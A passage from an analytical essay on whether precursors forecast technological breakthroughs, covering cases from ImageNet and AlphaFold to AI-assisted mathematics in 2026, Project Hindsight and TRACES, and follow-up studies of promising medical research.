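ImageNet had no comparable measure, because the contest scored only the final answer. The earliest sign was that convolutional networks were winning other contests on simpler pictures. This gave about a year's notice, but a forecaster would have had to judge whether success on traffic signs would carry over to ImageNet's more varied photographs. ImageNet's earlier results gave no warning, because the first large convolutional network entered in the contest broke the record.

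Specialists knew about the precursors in both fields. Krizhevsky and his colleagues cited Cireșan's work, and anybody in computer vision would have heard of LeCun. But most computer vision researchers expected little from convolutional networks. In 2012 the field's main conference rejected a paper in which LeCun's group used one to label scenes, and none of the five teams that lost to AlexNet had tried one. A year later, the vast majority of the 24 teams in the contest used them.

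Protein researchers changed their minds earlier than computer vision researchers did. At least eight of the 29 groups predicting contacts in 2014 used the new statistics, and most groups did by 2016, two years before AlphaFold appeared. They had less to give up because the new statistics corrected a known fault in a method many of them already used, while computer vision researchers had to abandon features they had spent years designing.

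Even so, informed people underestimated how close the protein breakthrough was. In May 2019, AlQuraishi calculated that AlphaFold's progress in 2018 was about twice the recent rate. He wrote that if the faster trend continued, average scores of about 85 on hard targets were conceivable in around five years. AlphaFold 2 reached that level in about a year and a half. He had identified the right measure and recognised that progress had sped up, but he couldn't have predicted by extrapolation that DeepMind was about to replace most of its method.

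In 2008 the organisers added a category for *refinement*, in which groups try to improve a rough model. They wrongly assumed that only detailed simulation of the forces between atoms could give atomic accuracy. In 2020, even the best refinement methods improved little more than half of their targets, and none came close to what AlphaFold 2 produced directly. A forecaster who thought refinement was necessary would have expected the breakthrough much later.

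Researchers also had AlphaFold's predictions for some proteins and failed to recognise them as the best. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, CASP groups modelled ten of the virus's proteins whose shapes nobody knew, and used programs that estimate accuracy to choose among the models. Only one program ranked an AlphaFold model first, and it did so for only one protein. When laboratories later worked out two of the shapes, AlphaFold's models were by far the most accurate. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that some of the programs failed because they gave higher scores to models that resembled the others, and AlphaFold's didn't.

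## Language models, reasoning and mathematics

The ideas behind today's language models mostly appeared in dated research papers, so the gap between each breakthrough and its precursor should be easy to measure. A 2026 essay measures that gap for thirteen milestones in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Its author claims that each milestone had a precursor 2 to 18 months earlier with 90% of the core idea, and that the breakthrough came when somebody simplified it.

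The essay's list has three exceptions, with gaps of 26 months, 28 months and about four years. The median gap is 12 months, so the claim holds as a rough tendency, though the 90% figure is only an impression. The bigger problem is how the author chose the precursors. Most of these milestones have several precursors, and the author excludes some of the older ones at least partly because they are too old, so the remaining gaps are bound to be short.

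### Three breakthroughs and their ancestors

The residual network, or ResNet, won the ImageNet contest in 2015 with far more layers than earlier winners. Very deep networks had been hard to train, partly because a correction travels backwards from the output through every layer, and each layer may shrink it. If each layer shrinks the correction by 10%, it is about 1/38,000 of its original size after 100 layers.

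In May 2015 Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, proposed a layer that information can bypass:

output = T × H(x) + (1 − T) × x

Here x is the input, H(x) is the output of an ordinary layer, and T is a gate between 0 and 1 that the network learns to set. When T is near 0, the input passes through almost unchanged, and so does the correction sent back during training. This design made it possible to train networks of hundreds of layers directly.

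Seven months later Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft published ResNet, which has no gate:

output = F(x) + x

The essay describes ResNet as a highway network with every gate held open. That is nearly right, but the two weights in the highway formula add up to 1, so both paths can't be fully open at once. ResNet is a special case only of a version with two independent gates.

This looks like the essay's best example, but He and colleagues called highway networks concurrent work, so these may be a parallel discovery and not a direct precursor. The bypass is also older than either paper. *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), the fuller account of highway networks, cites long short-term memory (LSTM) as the inspiration for the gates. LSTM is a network for sequences that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. The original version multiplied its memory by exactly 1 from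 one step to the next, which is closer to ResNet's plain addition than a highway layer is.

The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has even more candidates for its precursor. It relies on attention, which gives each word a weighted average of information from other words. In September 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to a translation program that read sentences one word at a time. In June 2016, Ankur Parikh and colleagues used attention without word-by-word reading to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The Transformer came out in June 2017, five weeks after a translation program from Facebook that used convolutions instead of reading word by word. The gap is therefore 33 months, 12 months or five weeks, depending on which of these counts as the precursor.

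Parikh and colleagues' 2016 paper included optional self-attention, in which the words of a single sentence attend to each other, and it raised their accuracy from 86.3% to 86.8%. The essay says the paper lacked self-attention. The paper was therefore closer to the Transformer than the essay allows, but that makes the essay's theory about simplification harder to defend. The essay credits the Transformer with deleting word-by-word reading, which the 2016 model had already done without. The Transformer's designers mostly added things. They ran several attention calculations side by side, stacked the layers and made the network generate text. One of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, had also worked on the 2016 paper, so nobody had to rediscover its ideas.

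Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, had the basic scheme, which is to destroy the structure in data slowly, a step at a time, and train a model to reverse the process. In June 2020 Jonathan Ho and colleagues found a very simple way to train one. They blend a picture with random noise,

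noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

where a ranges from nearly 1 (almost clean) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). The network guesses the noise, and training reduces the squared difference between the guess and the real noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the guessed noise at a time, over 1,000 steps.

In the essay, the precursor to this breakthrough is a 2019 paper by Yang Song and Stefano Ermon, who trained a network to find the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more like a real one. But the 2015 paper was also a direct precursor. Ho and colleagues took their framework from it, and reached their simple error measure through that framework's connection with the 2019 paper. The reason given in the essay for setting the 2015 paper aside is the five-year gap.

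| Breakthrough | Precursor the essay uses | Gap | Older ancestor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 2015 | Highway networks | 7 months | LSTM | 18 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | Attention for comparing sentences | 12 months | Attention for translation | 33 months |
| Diffusion models, 2020 | Song and Ermon's method | 12 months | Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues' scheme | 5 years |

We should also expect short gaps in a crowded field. If related papers come out at random at a rate of three a year, the latest one will be four months old on average when a breakthrough appears, even if it contributed nothing to the breakthrough. This is much like Korzekwa's boring explanation for the forerunner pattern in general.

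Only diffusion clearly lay dormant. Attention improved almost every year from 2014, and LSTM was widely used long before the first highway network, so those two cases look more like steady progress that outsiders noticed late.

### From worked solutions to reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, sometimes in thousands of words, before it answers. A standard language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each word it produces, so writing more words lets it do more computation on a hard problem. It can also use its earlier steps in later ones.

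In 2017 Wang Ling and colleagues collected about 100,000 algebra questions with solutions explained in ordinary language, and trained a network to write such explanations. It picked the right answer out of five about 36% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Four years later OpenAI trained a model on grade-school problems. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that the model scored 55% on a test where children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%, and that the researchers jumped up and down.

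In November 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained models to write out their intermediate steps on a "scratchpad" for tasks such as adding long numbers. Each kind of task needed its own set of worked examples for training. Two months later Jason Wei and colleagues showed that a large enough model can do this without the extra training if the prompt includes a few worked examples, a method they called chain-of-thought prompting. Eight examples raised the score of PaLM, then Google's largest language model, from 18% to 57% on the grade-school problems. The method did little for models with fewer than about 100 billion weights. This breakthrough came two months after its precursor if we count the scratchpad, or nearly five years after if we count Ling's work, which Wei and colleagues credited as pioneering.

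The next step was to train a model on its own successful reasoning. In March 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model attempt many problems, kept the solutions that ended in the right answer, trained the model on those, and repeated the process. On a test of common-sense questions, a model with 6 billion weights trained this way scored nearly as well as one thirty times larger.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first famous reasoning model. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a reward. On a qualifying test for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems in a single try, while OpenAI's previous model solved 12%. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a full recipe for a similar model, R1. An experimental version, trained only by rewarding correct answers and use of a set format, improved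 from 16% to 71% on the same test.

The essay's precursor to o1 is OpenAI's 2023 work, in which people labelled 800,000 individual reasoning steps as right or wrong. But DeepSeek's recipe used no such labels and is closer to Zelikman's method. The gap between Zelikman's work and o1 is 30 months.

The idea may have taken that long to succeed because the method needs a base model above some threshold of ability, and the base models of 2022 were probably below it for hard mathematics. If a model solves a typical problem once in five tries, the chance of at least one success in eight tries is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so researchers can collect correct reasoning for most of the problems and train on it. If the model succeeds only once in a thousand tries, eight tries produce correct reasoning for fewer than 1% of the problems.

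On this account, better base models were the missing part. A forecaster could have tracked their improvement by measuring the share of problems a model solves at least once in a hundred tries, which rises well before its score on a single try.

### What was stalling in late 2024

Two months after o1 came out, many news reports said that progress in AI had stalled. The Information, a technology news site, reported in November 2024 that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. In December Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told a conference that "pre-training as we know it will end", because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on.

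Pre-training is the first and then by far the most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a huge collection of text. Its returns had always diminished. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the prediction error falls in proportion to

(computing power)^(−0.05)

so ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%. Each further cut of that size costs ten times as much as the one before. A company can follow this curve exactly and still be disappointed with what its money buys.

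Models trained to reason were still improving. A week after Sutskever's talk, OpenAI announced that o1's successor, o3, had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems of which earlier models had solved 2%. Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and was a modest improvement, as the reports had suggested. Pre-training continued too, and when Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited part of the model's improvement to better pre-training.

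The reports were therefore roughly right about one component and wrong about AI as a whole. By the definition used for the superconductors, there was no plateau, because the best scores never stopped rising for even a year. Someone who applied Korzekwa's pattern and waited for a small advance to end the lull would have missed that the advance had already happened.

### From homework to open problems

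FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When the research group Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%. Epoch revised the problem set in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but no revision could account for much of the difference.

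The more public measure was whether AI could settle problems that mathematicians had failed to settle. AI made almost no progress on these until 2026, when it made a great deal in six months. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* together cover most of the steps.

| Date | Event |
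|---|---|
| July 2025 | Models solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| May 2026 | An OpenAI model disproves Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's Fable finds a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture of 1939 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's agents solve the Navier–Stokes problem |
| October 2026 | OpenAI releases hundreds of results at once |
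| November 2026 | Levent Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis |

Smaller advances came in between, and fewer people noticed them. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* reports one in algebraic geometry, where GPT-5 used techniques from a different part of the field. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had been stuck for at least a decade. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) gives the computing cost of all ten as about $2,000. (Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.)

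AI's mathematical ability progressed quickly and fairly steadily across a threshold. Scores rose first on school problems, then on olympiad problems, then on research exercises, each starting to climb as the one before it neared its ceiling. The number of famous problems solved stayed at zero throughout, because completing 80% of a proof does not solve a problem.

Even good tests could mislead people about how close the threshold was. In June 2026, *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* (Husain, 2026) reported that leading models had fallen short of top mathematicians on research-level problems. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen describes a theorem he had half proved in 2016, about how quickly the chance of winning a quantum game shrinks when people play many copies at once. He tried GPT-5.5 on the missing half, and it made little progress. About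 a month later, an unreleased OpenAI model had proved it. Yuen's test was sensible, but he ran it on a weaker model, and outsiders had no way to test the stronger one.

The October release also shows how often the model failed, which is rarely reported. According to the blogger thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. If each group solves one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. Each solution took an average of three hours of computing.

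*What the Machine Invented* (2026) sorts these results into those that needed a new mathematical device and those that combined known ones. A proof about how many electrons an atom can hold needed a new device, while a proof that a moving fluid can carry out any computation combined known ones, including Charles Bennett's reversible computing of 1973 and Cristopher Moore's "generalized shifts" of 1990. The known devices had been published for decades without anyone combining them in this way, much like the pairs of papers in Zhao and colleagues' study.

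### Fluid singularities before the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solving seven problems, one of which is whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI published a proof on 8 September 2026 that this can happen when a smooth outside force sets a fluid at rest moving.

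Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the human work behind this. For a long time few people looked for a blowup in these equations. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, says that ten years ago nobody believed there was one. Opinion began to change in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a spinning fluid in a cylinder and found strong signs of a blowup in the Euler equations, a simpler version without viscosity. Caltech's *Pushing the Boundaries of Fluid Equations* describes how Hou and Jiajie Chen later turned this into a proof. Most researchers then used the same method, using computers to find a likely blowup and bound the errors. Some worked with Google DeepMind, and Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems* covers their search.

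The proofs of 2026 came by another route. In his doctoral thesis of 2021, Luis Martínez-Zoroa, Córdoba's student, built blowups by hand, using an outside force. The force makes part of the problem easy. Anyone can choose a motion first and then work out what force would produce it:

force = acceleration + pressure gradient − viscous drag

(for a fluid of density 1). But when the motion blows up, the force usually does too, and the prize rules require a smooth force.

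Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa added together infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow at a smaller scale than the last. The total force on such a sum can fail to be smooth. As a made-up example, suppose the force on layer n has size 1/2ⁿ and varies over a distance of 1/4ⁿ. The sizes add up to 1, so the total force is finite. But the steepness of each layer's force is its size divided by its distance, which is 2ⁿ, so the total is infinitely steep somewhere. By 2023 they had constructed a blowup for the Euler equations with a rough force of this general kind.

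On 15 August 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used AI models from several companies to obtain a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They announced it late on 7 September. According to Quomodocumque's *Finite-time blowup*, the mathematician Terence Tao commented that the method didn't seem far in principle from the Navier–Stokes equations. He was right, and OpenAI published its proof about twelve hours after the announcement.

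Scientific American pointed out at the time that many experts had imagined the problem without an outside force, and that it wasn't clear whether the method would work without one. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge published a proof with no outside force.

This case shows steady progress on a route that few people followed. There was a notable advance every two or three years from 2013, and then three in about three months. The status of the official problem, which could only be open or solved, did not reflect this progress. The most popular line of research would not have been the best guide either, since Buckmaster says hardly anybody else he knew of was working with smooth forces.

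### Who should get the credit?

Buckmaster's suspicion is based on that last point. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*, he says OpenAI took up the forced approach after hearing about his progress with Alpöge. The two had used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, throughout the project. He says he asked whether the company had trained its model on their sessions and got no answer. He adds that he doesn't know whether it used their data and isn't accusing anyone.

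OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems and set their agents to work on all the open ones. They gave the official forced and unforced versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents, so on this account nobody had to tell them about the force. Nearly 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents over from the other prize problems, gave them the Euler solution, and had a Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the start. About 10,000 agents worked in the group that found it.

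OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and it recognises their priority on the forced Euler equations. It says anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. According to a firmer statement quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem*, Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the last two months can't have influenced the system in any way. The two statements are compatible because the project had run for about a year, so the firmer one covers the August breakthrough but not the earlier drafts.

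According to Quanta Magazine, both sides' proofs draw heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls them the heroes of the story. Exactly what OpenAI's agents took from their work is less clear. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

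Whatever happened with the data, the rumour alone gave OpenAI reason to think that a famous problem might be within reach of current AI. The researchers then used the Euler result to decide which problem to concentrate on. Both times they took a precursor as a sign of what might come next and moved their resources accordingly, and the second time they had the breakthrough within days.

### Yang–Mills and the missing Balabans

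Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the nuclear forces. Physicists use it with great success, but nobody had shown that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved this, and a committee of five physicists accepted the proof on 10 November. The second half of the prize problem, proving that the theory has no massless particles (the "mass gap"), is still unsolved.

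Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Balaban replaced continuous space and time with a fine grid and averaged out the smallest fluctuations, then the next smallest, and so on. At each stage he had to show that what remained was still under control, however fine the grid. He published this work in a long series of papers that very few people mastered.

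The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme had "no obvious showstoppers" but was very complicated. He believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. In that description, which *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) quotes, he and Arthur Jaffe had seen "ample indication" that known methods would work for a finite version of space, although they knew of no way to extend the result to infinite space.

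This precursor lay dormant for more than thirty years because too few people were willing to spend years on the details, a different reason from those behind the delays to penicillin and the laser. Specialists knew about it, understood its purpose and thought it would probably work. AI agents could supply the missing labour in bulk. OpenAI's model produced a written proof for pure Yang–Mills theory on 9 September, and the computer-checked version was finished on 16 October. If Witten is right, other half-finished programmes that are long but not mysterious may be completed next. He sees nothing comparable to build on for the mass gap, and guesses that it is "pretty far off".

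In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, by Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), the committee also wrote that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. Outsiders couldn't judge this at first because the committee held back the 1,147-page manuscript, which also covers two related theories. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* describes the manuscript's release later in November.

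Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects instead to calling the result half of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he argues that the model proved only that some limiting theory exists, without establishing the properties it should have, and that the prize rules specifically exclude such a proof. He does not object to the proof's logic.

### Eighteen years at rank 28

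An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B. Mathematicians are interested in the points on the curve where x and y are both fractions. They can construct a third such point from two others. The curve's *rank* is the number of independent points needed to generate all the rest, apart from a finite number of exceptions. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

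The highest known rank of an elliptic curve was 24 in 2000 and 28 in 2006, according to Spider's Web's *Matematycy bili ten rekord latami. Claude potrzebował kilku dni* (2026), and it stayed at 28 for 18 years. When Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in August 2024, another specialist, Andrej Dujella, said it had been "a big question whether this barrier could be broken" (SoylentNews' *New Elliptic Curve Breaks 18-Year-Old Record* reposts the interview). Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell, using an internal version of Claude, found a curve of rank at least 30 on 20 August 2026 and one of at least 31 three days later. By November the record was 32.

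The dates fit the pattern of a plateau that ended with a small advance and then a burst very well, but Quanta Magazine reported in November that the searches of 2026 used a technique Elkies had pioneered in 2006, the year the plateau began. Elkies took surfaces that can be sliced into infinitely many elliptic curves and looked for those where every curve starts with many independent points, about 17 in the best families. A computer then searches for the rare curves with many more. To save time, it first counts each curve's solutions in remainder arithmetic for many small primes, since curves with unusually many such solutions tend to have high rank.

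For the curve record, the method stayed the same and the search got better or larger, whereas the burst in superconductors after 1986 came from a new kind of material. Bischoff (2026), in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, writes that Alpöge and Howell used a relatively simple prompt, though both know the field well. Elkies had also kept using the technique, so it had not been dormant.

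The size of the jump depends on the baseline, as it did for light. From 2006 to 2024 the record rose by one, so the two steps of August 2026 represent 36 years of progress at that rate. They took two years, so they came 34 years early. But from 2000 to 2024 the record rose by five, and at that rate the same two steps came less than eight years early, which wouldn't count as a discontinuity under AI Impacts' ten-year rule. No breakthrough has followed so far, since the question of whether ranks have a limit is as open as it was.

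### Forty-five days before the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis of 1859 is about where the zeta function equals zero. Apart from some easily described exceptions, all the zeros lie in a strip of width 1, and the hypothesis is that the rest lie on its centre line. Until October 2026, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region at the edge of the strip that gets thinner higher up. On 6 October, OpenAI's large release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which means there are no zeros in a band of constant width.

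Alpöge published the full proof 45 days later. In the Hindustan Times article *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating called the October result "a colossal shock" and the November one several orders of magnitude more shocking. The October result was certainly a precursor, but it is harder to say whether it was a direct one because mathematicians are still working through 17 million lines of Lean.

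This precursor was well known, but it doesn't seem to have changed people's forecasts enough. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Tao suggested in October that humans and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050. Understanding AI reports that the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed forecasters with good track records, who gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Clay problem by the end of 2026.

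The hypothesis may also have been proved without AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had shown it to colleagues months before. Mathematicians are still checking it. If the proof is correct, human methods were also enough to prove the hypothesis in 2026, and the people who knew that in the summer had better warning than anyone watching AI.

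## How often promising advances lead to anything

Nearly every precursor in the cases so far preceded a breakthrough, because people usually find precursors by searching backwards from a famous result. This search almost always finds something, since every invention builds on earlier work, but it misses advances that no breakthrough followed.

Some advances that looked very promising are missing from the list of famous precursors because they never led to a breakthrough. In 1994 the cover of *Nature* announced the discovery of the osteoporosis gene. A study of a few hundred people had suggested that variants of one gene explained 75% of the inherited differences in bone density. In *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (2006), John Ioannidis, a physician who studies how reliable medical research is, writes that other papers cited the study more than 1,000 times and that over 100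 further studies tried to replicate it. A collaboration that studied about 100 times as many people then found that the gene explained less than 1%.

False starts also come before real breakthroughs. Before doctors had drugs that suppress HIV well, 25 randomised trials reported that treatments significantly improved survival. Ioannidis thinks several of those benefits weren't real, but a historian working backwards from the effective drugs could easily count those results as early progress.

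Knowing the outcome also makes it easier to count a minor advance as a precursor. Korzekwa admits that he has no clear cutoff for which cases fit his pattern. Before nuclear weapons, he finds a notable advance in conventional explosives, but by his own figures their energy per kilogram rose by only 20% in the century before 1945. Probably no one in 1944 would have taken that as a sign that nuclear weapons were coming.

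### Two studies that looked backwards

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense tried to find out which research had improved its weapons. For Project Hindsight, teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 systems, including missiles, torpedoes and a navigation satellite, looking for anything in each that its predecessor had lacked. They asked the designers where each idea had come from, then asked the people the designers named, and so on until they reached the originator. They counted each idea, together with the first demonstration that it could work, as one "event".

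*Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), a final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, covers 710 events, 91% of them in technology and 9% in science. Only about 0.3% came from undirected research, which scientists do to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem.

The National Science Foundation, which funds a lot of undirected research, commissioned a reply called TRACES. TRACES worked backwards from five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, and classed about 70% of the events it found as "non-mission" research, meaning the scientists had no particular application in mind.

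Critics of Hindsight mostly objected to its short time window. Its teams generally traced technology back only to about 1945 and science to 1935, while TRACES went back to the 1850s. According to Hindsight's own report, some undirected research took 20 years or more to reach a weapon, compared with about nine years for directed research. A short window would therefore miss more of the undirected research.

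The dates in TRACES make it possible to estimate how much the window matters. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), 70% of the non-mission events and 38% of the mission-oriented ones had already happened 20 years before the innovation. The table starts with 100 events, 70 of them non-mission, and assumes that the other 30 all had the timing of mission-oriented research. It then drops the older events.

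| Events counted | Non-mission | Other | Non-mission share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Last 30 years | 49 | 23 | 68% |
| Last 20 years | 21 | 19 | 53% |
| Last 10 years | 11 | 11 | 48% |

Even within a ten-year window, non-mission research accounts for about half of the events. The window therefore explains some of the disagreement, but most of it must come from what the researchers chose to count.

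Hindsight left out everything that a weapon shared with its predecessor, which excluded most of the older science. Newton's laws didn't count towards a new missile, for example, because the old missile depended on them too. The teams also gave every event equal weight, so the transistor counted the same as a better way of welding aluminium. TRACES covered only new civilian products and stopped when each one was introduced, so it missed the engineering that came afterwards. The researchers for each innovation also classified events by their own judgement.

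The magazine defends Hindsight's window by pointing out that events became rarer towards its far edge, which suggests that few lay beyond it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the older an idea is, the more likely the previous weapon already used it. Hindsight's rules would therefore have left fewer old events to count anyway.

Hindsight and TRACES each reached the conclusion that suited its sponsor. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, mostly blames the National Science Foundation, which he accuses of using unscientific studies to discredit Hindsight in advance. But neither side needed to invent evidence, because different rules for identifying precursors can reverse the conclusion. People who follow the same rules can agree closely on a list of precursors. When two Hindsight teams studied the same torpedo separately, one found almost 40% more events than the other,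 but its list included about 90% of the other team's.

Neither study could show how often research leads to something useful. The Hindsight report says it had no control group and did not investigate failures, partly because a failure is hard to define. The Navaho missile never entered service, for example, but the report calls it a very productive source of technology for other weapons.

The report also concludes that every field needs several sources of funding. It bases this on a sample of important scientific contributions in which other experts had disagreed about the approach's merit, and the scientist had broken away and found new funding. The advice may be good, but only a study of failures could support it, and nobody counted the scientists who broke away and found new funding but made no important contribution.

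One of Hindsight's findings is still useful to forecasters. About 60% of the events behind the Minuteman II missile happened after its development had begun, as did 41% of those behind the Lance missile, so a list of precursors made when either project started would have missed many of them. Officials had approved Lance after assurances that the necessary knowledge already existed, but the engineers had extrapolated too optimistically from their experience.

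### Following promises forward

To learn how often promising advances succeed, a researcher has to choose them without regard to what happened next. Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) did this in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*. They searched six leading journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, for articles from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They found 101 such articles and checked what had become of each advance by October 2002.

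| Stage reached | Number | Share of the 101 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 | 5% |
| Extensively used | 1 | 1% |

Because these numbers are small, the true share of such promises that reach a licence within about 20 years could be anywhere from 2% to 11%, even if the 101 articles are a random sample.

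Most of the promising advances were never tested in a randomised trial. Those without a published human study after 10 to 12 years were unlikely ever to get one. Penicillin waited about that long before the Oxford group took it up, so it was lucky to be taken up at all. In Van Raan's count of neglected physics papers, 1 in 2,700 later attracted attention, which also suggests that neglect is usually permanent.

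Ioannidis's *Materializing research promises* gives two possible reasons for the low success rate. Medicine may be bad at turning discoveries into treatments, or the discoveries may have been less promising than they seemed. Biologists of that period often studied one or two chemical pathways, while common diseases can involve dozens or hundreds of genes. Old journals could contain good treatments that nobody uses if the first reason is right, but if the second is right, most of the neglected ideas were rightly neglected.

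The best predictor of human testing was whether a company had been involved from the start. Work with an industry author reached human testing about eight times as fast, with a margin of error from 3 to 19. Ioannidis later gave the figure as tenfold. Companies may have picked the better ideas, or they may have had the money and motive to continue. Either way, a forecaster would have benefited from asking who was ready to pay for the next step.

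The size of a laboratory effect seems to be a worse guide. Ioannidis describes a review of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals. The treatments that went on to human trials had reduced brain damage in animals about as much as those that didn't. A better animal result therefore did little to get a treatment into human trials, though the comparison doesn't show which treatments would have worked in people.

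Twenty years may be too short a follow-up. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues reported in 2008 that treatments that had become the subject of very highly cited clinical research took a median of 24 years to get from their first description to the first such study. Laura McNamee and colleagues reported in 2017 that drugs approved in the United States from 2010 to 2014 had reached approval a median of 36 years after research on their targets began to grow rapidly.

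If the 101 promising technologies needed that long, many successes would have come after 2002. But their time is counted from a later point, when a finding already looked good enough for a leading journal. The success rate also has a rough upper limit of 19%, which it would reach if all 19 technologies with a favourable trial were eventually licensed. It could be higher only if some of the others recovered from a worse start.

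Both studies of delays looked only at successes, so they show how long success takes but not how likely it is. The 5% figure doesn't apply directly to other fields, because a new drug has to be safe as well as effective, while a new algorithm may need only a few days of testing.

### What a warning sign is worth

For most technologies, nobody has tracked a list of promising advances to see how many led to anything. A forecaster can still use Bayes' rule to estimate, from three numbers, how likely a breakthrough is after a promising sign. The figures in this example are invented.

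Suppose that the chance of a jump in a given period is 2%. Some sign, such as a small advance after a plateau, comes before 80% of jumps, but it also appears in 20% of the periods that have no jump. In 1,000 periods there will be 20 jumps, and the sign will precede 16 of them. It will also appear in 196 of the other 980 periods. The chance of a jump once the sign has appeared is therefore

16 ÷ (16 + 196) = 7.5%

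The sign nearly quadruples the chance of a jump from 2%, but more than nine times out of ten no jump follows. Without the sign, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Chance of a jump after the sign |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| Sign precedes 100% of jumps, not 80% | 9.3% |
| Chance of a jump is 4%, not 2% | 14.3% |
| Sign appears in 10% of periods without a jump, not 20% | 14.0% |
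| Sign appears in 2% of periods without a jump | 45% |

A sign that appeared before every jump, rather than 80% of them, would barely improve the forecast. Doubling the chance of a jump would help about as much as halving the false alarms, but a forecaster can't make jumps more common. A more specific sign might reduce false alarms tenfold, so the false-alarm rate is usually the number most worth improving.

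Unfortunately, studies that start from famous breakthroughs, as Korzekwa's did, measure only the 80%.

The technologies Heninger studied spent about 45% of their time on plateaus. Even if every jump followed a plateau, seeing one would raise a 2% chance of a jump to only about 4%.

Ioannidis uses the same arithmetic to explain why so many medical results are false. Suppose one treatment works for every ten that don't. A small trial might have a 20% chance of a positive result for a treatment that works, and a 5% chance for one that doesn't. A positive result is then correct less than 30% of the time, even without bias.

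### Was everything speeding up?
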